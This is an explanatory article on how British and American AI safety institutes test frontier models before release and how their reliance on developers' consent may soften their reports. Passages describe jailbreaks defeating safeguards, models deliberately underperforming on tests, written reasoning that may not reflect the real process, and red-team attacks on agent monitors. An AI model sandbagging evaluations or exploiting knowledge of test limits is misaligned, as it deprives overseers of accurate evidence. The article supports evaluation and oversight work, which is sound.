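# AI safety institutes and their dependence on developers' consent to test models before release

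## What a safety institute does and what it needs from developers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and several other countries followed. Both institutes test some models before release, but for most of their history they needed the consent of the company that built the model, which could legally refuse, limit or end their access. This raises the question of whether an institute would publish findings a company dislikes when the company could respond by withdrawing access.

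### The two institutes

The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI then went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. Shortly before the move, it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

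Its American counterpart, which started as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. In October 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

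CAISI is much the smaller of the two. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought this too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Without such a law, an administration can change the centre's name and duties, which has now happened twice. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office.

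Neither institute is a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated from the start that the institute would not determine regulation, declare any system safe or bear responsibility for release decisions. One reason is that AISI, in its first year, judged the science of testing too immature to support certificates of safety, since a test can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks, along with unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is unusual for a body that tests the same technology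 for dangers.

### One test, from request to release

AISI begins a pre-deployment test by choosing a model. It lacks the staff to test everything, so it estimates which models are most likely to have harmful capabilities. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, relied on rough proxies such as the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use the model. AISI then needs the developer's consent. The developer also controls much of what AISI knows at this stage, because only the developer can say for certain what it is training and when it plans to launch. It can decline the request, or mention a new model so late that little time remains for testing.

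The institute and the developer then negotiate which version the testers will get, for how long, and who may see the results. The developer has an unreleased product to protect. The institute keeps its methods confidential because a company that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, so it also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its queries. If the two sides cannot agree, the test does not happen, because the institute has no legal power to require it.

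Testers commonly send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer controls the version, the number of queries and which safeguards are switched on. AISI uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, and only staff on a named list may know the details. The developer can change the model after giving the institute access and before launch, so the version tested may differ from the one the public receives. AISI has considered running most of its tests on an earlier "proxy" model to gain time, but how similar the proxy must be to the final model remains an open question.

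The testing itself follows a plan that the institute writes in advance. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff design the tests, review them and even draft the report of results before the model arrives, so that no days go to waste. The work then proceeds in three tiers:

- **Automated tests** take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The model answers question sets, which a second model grades against experts' marking schemes, and attempts practical tasks such as finding a hidden file on a target computer.
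- **Manual work** takes another one to two weeks. It follows if the first results suggest a jump in a dangerous ability. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model and devise new attacks on its safeguards.
- **Expert testing** can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and the institute may run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine.

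How much an institute can test depends on how much time the developer allows. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI law treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under AISI's own schedule, that is enough time for automated tests and little else. If such a short test finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, because testers with only a few days can reuse old methods but can rarely build new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

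The institute then reports privately to the developer, ideally before launch. The developer may strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or do nothing. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and the developer has no duty to act on it.

Publication is optional, and AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results and would hold back proprietary and security-sensitive material. Some of this restraint is sensible, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be dangerous. But when no report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish, or preferred not to upset the company. After testing, the developer alone decides whether to release the model.

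### What each level of access reveals

Institutes can have different levels of access to a model, and some findings require deeper access. The shallowest level is the public interface that any customer uses. It is the right place to test how well a product's safeguards work in practice. When the AI Security Institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) defeated the safeguards. It is harder to use the public interface to measure what a model could do without safeguards, because refusals hide its full ability and query limits may leave testers with too few answers for a sound statistical result.

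To find out what a model can do, testers need a safeguards-off version, with its refusals and filters disabled. If a model declines a question about a dangerous pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safety training blocked the answer. Only a version that does not refuse can settle the question. Testers can try to jailbreak the ordinary version instead, but this uses up scarce testing days, and if they fail, they still do not know whether a more skilled attacker would succeed. AISI calls access to safeguards-off models essential to good testing.

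A model may score badly on a test because it can't do the task or because it deliberately underperformed, and its final answer looks the same either way. Testers may be able to tell which happened if they can see the model's reasoning, the text that many models produce before answering. This evidence is imperfect, since the written reasoning may not match the process that actually produced the answer.

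Fine-tuning, or extra training on data the testers choose, shows what a model could do if someone else trained it further. A few thousand examples from a specialist field may bring out an ability that no prompt had revealed. Such a finding matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, because a customer could train the model the same way after launch.

A still deeper form of access is to the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Testers who can examine and alter the model's internal workings can look for signals associated with dishonesty, for example, or intervene directly to bring out behaviour that prompting does not reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing alone had not revealed. The institute does not need its own copy of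 the weights for this, because the developer can let testers work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Internal documents and conversations with staff help evaluators learn about the company as well as the model. A developer might, for example, publish only the results it obtained with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. An outsider would need the full internal reports to notice. Evaluators often get much less. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which gave some reassurance, but METR could not check the claim. Staff can also tell testers which techniques draw the best performance from a model, which saves days when testing time is short. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an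 employee's, began work only in late 2026.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they give testers. Some of the numerical outputs that testers find useful can also reveal a model's size and design. Testers who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes up staff time just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. That seems right for documents and most kinds of model access, but less certain for the weights, because a single leak could give away a company's main asset. A refusal therefore does not show that a developer has something to hide, but while access depends on the developer's consent, nobody outside the company can check whether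 its stated reason is the true one.

### Open-weight models and testing after release

All of this applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access to them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An institute can then run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, remove the safeguards, fine-tune it and study its internal workings, all without anyone's permission. CAISI has done this with Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. As a result, an American agency can examine a Chinese company's open-weight model more freely than an American company's closed model.

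An institute still needs the developer's consent to test an open-weight model before release, just as it does for a closed one. Early testing is arguably more important for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. After release, the institute can test the model without consent, but the weights do not come with the training data, the internal test reports or anyone to explain them.

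Testing after release is a poor substitute for the same reason. If AISI started on launch day and worked through its three tiers in order, a serious finding could take a month or more to emerge, and misuse could begin much sooner. In work with the company Faculty AI in 2023, AISI found that users could break one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and little skill. Even if breaking a newer model's safeguards took several days, attackers would still finish well before the testers. The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it after a warning, but that doesn't undo harm already done. Later tests are still useful because developers add tools such as web search after launch, and these can give a model abilities that it did not have when the institute first tested it.

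The institutes have lacked three powers that would make them less dependent on developers. They could not compel access, so a developer that refused a test faced no penalty. They could not compel disclosure of internal results, training details or launch plans, so they often had to take a company's account on trust. They also could not delay a release, even if a test was unfinished or had found something alarming. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that the British institute's access rested instead on promises that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made around the Bletchley summit. In March 2025 AISI's director said that companies shared unreleased models, though no regulation required it, because they wanted to know about any dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reporting for the regulatory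 news service MLex).

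## Why consent might soften a tester, and why it might not

Companies may well let an institute test their models because they want to know about the dangers, but that doesn't tell us how they would react if the institute published an embarrassing result. A handful of developers release new frontier models every few months, so an institute deals with the same companies repeatedly. Its staff may be writing up their findings on one model while asking the same company for early access to the next. If they expect the company to refuse because of a critical report, they have a reason to soften it.

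### How the pressure would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure as implicit. Developers volunteer for testing and have most of the bargaining power over its terms, while outside assessors need good relations with them to see future models. Testers can feel this pressure without any threat if they believe, even wrongly, that a company might retaliate.

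The pressure could affect a report at several stages. When staff plan the tests, they could leave out a question likely to produce an awkward answer. When they write up the results, they could call a serious weakness a minor one. They could also delay the report until well after the launch, when fewer customers and journalists are paying attention, or never publish it. Outsiders would struggle to detect most of this, because an institute has good reasons to keep some results private and a report with a narrow scope can still be entirely accurate.

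Companies' interests seem to influence what testers look for. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current methods are better suited to companies than to regulators or the public, because companies favour tests of performance and of problems that could hurt their reputation. This does not prove that any tester held back, because companies have done much of the work on testing methods and outsiders may simply have adopted what existed.

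A developer can also get a gentler report by choosing who tests its models, without influencing the testers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at the access that six developers offered to outside researchers. Because the developers ran their own programmes, they could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. This is a bigger problem for academics than for a national institute, which a company cannot easily replace with a friendlier one. But a company could still turn the institute away, let a non-profit test its model and truthfully announce that outsiders had examined the model.

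*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluator's independence by whether it can choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing from one release to the next, and probe a model aggressively without risking its access. An institute that tests closed models by consent falls short of this standard even if it has never changed a report to please a company. Falling short means that the institute is exposed to pressure, but doesn't show that it has given in.

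Contracts between developers and evaluators make it harder to find out whether consent softens a tester. Brundage and colleagues note that the two sides nearly always negotiate their terms privately, including the right to publish, and that regulators and the public rarely see them. An institute's silence about a model may therefore reflect a contract rather than its own choice.

### How this differs from other kinds of capture

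*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that independent evaluation is open to capture because it depends on the goodwill of a few companies. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. People usually associate capture with lobbying, money and jobs, and most research on it concerns those channels.

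For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 about how companies influence policy, mostly in the United States. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider important, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Experts in nine interviews named information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, and experts in seven named the high status that officials give to technical experts and famous executives. Some also mentioned donations and the "revolving door", in which officials take jobs in industry and industry staff move into government.

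Dependence on access could affect an institute that has resisted all of these. Its staff might have a secure public budget, no interest in working for a developer and a low opinion of the company, and still hold back a finding so they can test the next model. The nearest match in Wei and colleagues' scheme is the private threat, which they left out of their analysis as less relevant to the United States. Losing access also resembles information management, since the company withholds something officials need to see.

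A legal right to test models would address a tester's fear of losing access, and a two-year ban on taking industry jobs after leaving an institute would address her hope of being hired by the company, but neither would help with the other problem. A tester can also face both, because the companies whose models AISI tests pay better than it does and recruit from the same small group of specialists.

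An institute can depend on developers' consent without being captured. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires that industry influence bring about a policy outcome that harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point, and the researchers caution against declaring it captured while the debate continues. To show that dependence on consent has led to an institute's capture, one would need evidence that it withheld or weakened something the public should have known, and did so to keep its access.

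### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a tester's fear of losing access would outweigh the value of speaking out. The real numbers are unknown.

Suppose that testing the current model is worth 1 unit to an institute that cares only about the public good. Each later test is worth 0.8 times as much as the one before, because the future is uncertain and early warnings are more useful. All future tests are then worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, or 4 units in total. Suppose also that publishing an unwelcome finding now is worth 1 unit. If publication would end all access with probability *p*, the institute expects to lose 4*p* by publishing. Publishing therefore has a net benefit only if *p* is below 0.25.

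More generally, let *c* be the value of candour, *V* the value of all future access and *s* the share of that access which candour puts at risk. Candour pays when *p* is less than *c* / (*sV*). Laws and the number of developers change *s*:

| Situation | Value at risk | Candour pays if the chance of losing it is |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, or several acting as one, can end all access | 4 | below 0.25 |
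| The law protects 70% of the access | 1.2 | below 0.83 |
| There are five equal developers and only one can leave | 0.8 | anything, even 1 |
| There are five equal developers and all leave together | 4 | below 0.25 |

In the first case, even an institute that was neither timid nor corrupt would stay quiet if it saw a one-in-three chance of being shut out, because it would be giving up one publication to protect many future tests. Even a partial legal right to access can change this. If the law protects 70% of its access, the institute should publish unless it is almost sure of retaliation.

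Having several developers helps an institute even without a law, provided they act separately. An institute that offends one of five risks only 0.8 units, less than the value of speaking out. This protection disappears if the companies react together, or if someone else makes them do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

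The result also depends heavily on how much an institute values the future. If each later model counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, future access would be worth 9 and the threshold would fall to about 0.11. With a factor of 0.5, future access would be worth 1, and candour would be the better choice unless retaliation were certain. An institute with a long and secure future therefore has more to lose by offending a developer than one that expects to close next year.

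The calculation leaves out partial retaliation. A company could offer four days of testing where it used to offer three weeks, or leave the safeguards switched on. That would harm the institute less than a complete ban, but it is also more likely, since the company could blame a tight launch schedule. The calculation also leaves out private reporting. An institute might take a finding to the developer and to ministers, and get the problem fixed without publishing anything. But future access is worth less to an institute that never publishes bad news. If half the value of a test comes from the freedom to publish such news, that institute's future access is worth 2 units, and its threshold rises to 0.5.

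The largest omission is the benefit developers get from being tested. The probability of retaliation depends on how a developer weighs that benefit against the harm from damaging reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test is worth 1 unit to the company, a damaging report does 3 units of harm, and one test in five leads to such a report. The expected harm per test is 0.6, so the company does better to keep sharing its models. If half of the tests led to damaging reports, the expected harm would be 1.5 and the company would do better to stop. An institute that is useful to developers can therefore be somewhat candid without losing access, but its access would be in danger if damaging reports became common, which could happen because the models had become more dangerous.

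### Evidence from pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on how testers respond to such incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost, which suggests that auditors sometimes did not take the readings.

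Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They assigned about half of the plants at random to a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

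- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract suspicion than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.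 Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

This is strong evidence that the terms of a job can change what competent professionals report. It applies only partly to safety institutes, because the auditors depended on the plants for their income, whereas taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. Assigning auditors at random most resembles a legal right of access, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor it disliked. But the four changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that their results may not hold in other industries or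 countries.

The institutes are worse placed than the auditors in one respect, because their results are harder to check. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but AI tests have no agreed pass mark and few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after the engineers had rechecked one of their plants. A second evaluator with access to the same model might similarly make an institute more accurate.

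### Evidence from share analysts

Share analysts, who forecast companies' profits and tell investors which shares to buy, are a closer comparison because, like testers, they rely on access that the company can withdraw. American companies could brief some analysts privately and ignore others until October 2000, when a federal rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred public companies from giving important information to selected analysts before everyone else.

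*Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) tested whether managers punished analysts who recommended against their companies' shares. The researchers could not listen to private conversations, so they compared the accuracy of analysts' profit forecasts. If managers help friendly analysts and cut off critical ones, the friendly analysts' forecasts should improve more, relative to their rivals' forecasts, after a recommendation. In a sample of about 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002, analysts who raised their recommendation gained more in accuracy than those who lowered it. The researchers found this effect before the rule came in, but no statistical evidence of it afterwards.

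Companies could shut out a stock analyst without a formal ban. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto listed unreturned phone calls, cancelled meetings, exclusion from company events and questions that managers refused to answer on conference calls. Most of these have equivalents in AI testing, where staff can be slow to reply or too busy to explain how a model works.

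Matsumoto reasoned that analysts who expected punishment would be less willing to criticise, but the study measured only the punishment, not how many analysts kept quiet. The Gujarat trial, by contrast, recorded false reports but not what happened to auditors who told the truth. The analyst study's evidence that the rule worked is also limited, because its data cover only about 20 months after the rule took effect and could have missed a weaker form of favouritism.

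Later research suggests that some did survive. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, used transcripts from after the rule came in. Everyone could hear these calls, but managers still decided who got to ask a question. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get a turn, and those who downgraded a company got fewer turns unless they were prestigious.

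The companies that restrict access most may also have the most to hide. The study *Casting Conference Calls* reports that firms which mostly let optimistic analysts ask questions on their calls later had more bad earnings surprises and had to correct their accounts more often. Firms were more likely to favor these analysts when they were about to issue shares. If AI developers behave the same way, institutes will lose access to the models that most need testing. Reassuring reports could then appear simply because the worrying models never reached the testers.

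Researchers disagree about how much private access helped analysts after the rule took effect. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) found that analysts whose firms hosted investor conferences with a company's managers made more accurate and timely forecasts than other analysts. A later version of the paper (2015) cites a 2012 literature survey that instead concluded the rule had largely ended the advantage.

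The analyst studies suggest that a right of access for AI testing will work better if it also guarantees enough time, a version of the model without safeguards, and answers from staff. If a law guaranteed only a connection to the company's servers, the company could still use many of the tactics that Matsumoto described. Mayew's result on prestige is more encouraging for AISI, which is large and well known, because a company would attract more notice by shutting out a national institute than by ignoring a small non-profit. The comparison is limited, though, because an analyst who loses access can also lose clients, since investors may pay for tips about next quarter's profits. An institute has no clients to lose, and its government has other ways to put pressure on a company.

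### The case for consent

One argument for voluntary testing is that developers benefit from it. A safety institute can draw on secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that a private company does not have. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, gives this as a reason institutes can be useful testers, and quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on the importance of outside testing. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon has few better testers to turn to. Outside testing also gives the company credibility with customers and politicians, who have little reason to trust its verdict on its own product.

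Developers have a reason to put up with an institute's criticism, because it makes the institute's approval more credible. The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations carry weight because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest, including in its choice of which risks to examine. A company would gain little from the approval of an institute known never to publish anything unwelcome. But a developer only needs an institute to be critical enough for people to believe it, and that may be less critical than the public would want.

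Supporters of consent also argue that a company will tell a trusted partner more than it would tell an enforcer. If the tester can impose a fine, or belongs to a body that can, the company's lawyers have reason to check every document and hand over only what the law demands. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that developers may be wary even of assessors they have agreed to host, because those assessors could uncover improprieties that create legal risks. An engineer might casually mention to a partner that a model behaved strangely in training, while an enforcer would have to know to ask about it.

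The institutes' experience gives this argument some support. Brundage and colleagues cite the tests that AISI and CAISI ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of deeper access than evaluators usually get, and the companies granted it voluntarily. But they also found that evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen training data or the inner workings of a model. Voluntary access has gone beyond the public interface but remains far short of full access. Finding out whether compulsion would secure more would require a comparison with a compulsory system that had been running for some time.

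Voluntary terms can also change as fast as the technology. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. It was the first assessment of its kind. By September the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to hosting such assessors. A legislature would have struggled to pass a law in that time, and a law drafted in 2023 might have guaranteed access to chatbots but not to agents working inside the companies. But a company can also withdraw voluntary access quickly, and a law can grant broad rights and leave the technical details to a regulator.

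Relying on consent may also help an institute recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has attracted leading specialists although it pays less than private companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described its staff as free of the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. People who want to do original research on dangerous capabilities may prefer a research institute to an inspectorate that fills in compliance forms. This seems plausible, but it is more an argument against making researchers do the enforcement than against legal access. One agency could have the power to demand a test while another carries it out.

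These arguments give more reason to trust an institute to find problems than to tell the public about them. A cooperative company may reveal a flaw early and repair it before launch, which makes people safer even if they never hear of it. If the company refuses to make the repair, publication is one of the few ways an institute without regulatory powers can press it to act, but publishing could also lead the company to withdraw the institute's access.

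### What each view predicts

If dependence on consent softens testers, one would expect an institute to be franker about models that it can test without permission. Its reports on open-weight models would name the developer and describe weaknesses bluntly, while its reports on closed models would be vaguer, later or missing. Critical findings about closed models might appear without the company's name. One would also expect companies to cut back access after harsh reports, at least occasionally, since otherwise the testers would have little to fear, and an institute to become more outspoken once it gains a legal right of access.

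If the need for consent does little harm, an institute should be able to publish serious criticism of a named developer and still receive that developer's next model. Access should deepen over the years as trust grows. When access does end, the cause should usually be something other than criticism, such as a security scare or a dispute between governments. Developers should also turn out to share less, or more slowly, where the law compels them to share.

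Some of the most obvious evidence fits both views. A tester that says nothing about a model may fear losing access, or may have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A long period without retaliation could show that companies tolerate criticism, or that testers have published nothing companies would want to punish. A report that criticises a named company while that company still controls access to its next model is more informative, because a tester acting out of fear would not have published it.

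Comparing one institute's reports on open and closed models would come closest to Duflo and colleagues' comparison of the same auditors under two systems. CAISI's record is poorly suited to this because the open-weight models it has examined publicly come from Chinese companies, and an American agency has political reasons to be hard on those whether or not it fears losing access to American ones. A comparison using AISI's record would be fairer, if one adjusted for the extra time and freedom testers have with a model they can download.

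## 2023 to 2025: promises, first tests and late access

Between July 2023 and May 2024, leading AI developers endorsed three voluntary public statements about safety testing. None contained a clear promise to give a government institute a model before release. British ministers described the second as though it did, which led to a dispute in 2024 over whether companies had broken their word.

### The White House and Bletchley Park

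In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the Biden administration, including "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", in wording quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). The tests would cover areas such as misuse, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). But "external" could mean any outsider the company chose to hire. The Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

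The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company slightly behind its rivals could launch its best model yet, untested, without breaking them. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), eight more companies signed in September, by which time the White House was comparing each new model with the signatory's own best one. This narrowed the gap, although each company still judged for itself whether a new model was more powerful overall.

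British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models to the taskforce that later became AISI. At Bletchley Park on 2 November, he brought together ten national governments, the European Union and nine companies. These were the seven that had made commitments to the White House, plus the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. In the UK government's statement from the meeting, *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders did the testing. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model, and it sets no minimum testing time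 or penalty.

The government's own descriptions went further. Sunak announced a "historic agreement" in the UK government press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In the same release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let AISI test their frontier models before deployment.

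Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks. His evidence was published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). When the Labour MP Dawn Butler suggested that one side could still control access, he replied that the agreement was non-binding and that, in theory, the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". He believed that they had entered into it in good faith.

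The companies may have given private assurances that went beyond the public statement. Clifford said that officials were negotiating separate access agreements with the three developers from June, and that these were hugely complex because of commercial and security interests. Under the modest terms he described, AISI would test models in the form the public would use, without access to the weights, and the companies would not log its queries. Testers would therefore run into the same refusals as ordinary customers.

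Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the voluntary approach mainly by arguing that it was faster than legislation. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that new models would arrive within six months, while a law takes about a year to pass. But Clifford had already told MPs that he expected very strong commercial pressure on OpenAI to release GPT-4's successor early, which gave them a reason to doubt that developers' goodwill would last. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, when it had no serious competitor in chatbots.

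MPs also asked about the institute's independence, and the answers concerned financial interests. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired AISI without pay, had agreed to sell any holdings related to its work. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said she had gone through his portfolio line by line. The institute had no comparable safeguard against its dependence on companies for access, because it was designed to work that way.

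### Seoul

Sixteen companies made the third set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and a few more joined later. They agreed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to publish a framework defining the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

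These promises were more demanding than the Bletchley statement, but they added little on government testing. The companies promised to consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments and by other bodies those governments thought suitable. Most of the leading signatories were American, so this gave the British institute no standing of its own. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, which a company could do by reporting that no government had tested them.

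Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international AI safety report commissioned at Bletchley, called the commitments an important step. He added that regulation would need to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

### The missing models of 2024

By the Seoul summit, the Bletchley understanding was already in trouble. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing AISI to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so.

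Most later accounts rest on the Politico report, which relied on unnamed people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited "recent reporting" when it wrote in May that voluntary agreements were fraying and that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI requested. The House of Commons committee cited Politico directly and qualified the claim with "if true". Repetition of the claim therefore adds little evidence for it.

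The accounts also differ on which companies had promised what. Politico named four companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI). The Ada Lovelace Institute named Microsoft instead of Meta, and Clifford counted nine. The difference affects which companies could have broken a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most to explain because they had agreed to early access in June 2023. Meta's known commitment was the much vaguer statement from Bletchley.

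Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before deployment was a good idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither denied Politico's account. Clark's point was reasonable at the time, since nobody had yet run such tests routinely and AISI was only a few months old. Clegg's objection would apply however good AISI's tests became.

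In April, Donelan declined to confirm to the Commons which models AISI would test before release. When a reporter asked during the Seoul summit about the missing access, her department replied that the agreements reached there "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A week later, the department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether AISI had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide.

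The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, described Bletchley as an agreement "that developers would submit new models" to AISI, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. MPs were therefore holding companies to the ministers' version of the deal, which the companies had not signed.

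In January 2025 a new government replied that AISI was working with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. Naming a company that refused access would have been one of the few penalties available without a new law, and ministers chose not to use it. They may have been afraid of losing access. But the government may also have signed confidentiality terms, or the companies may have started to cooperate and ministers saw no reason to embarrass them.

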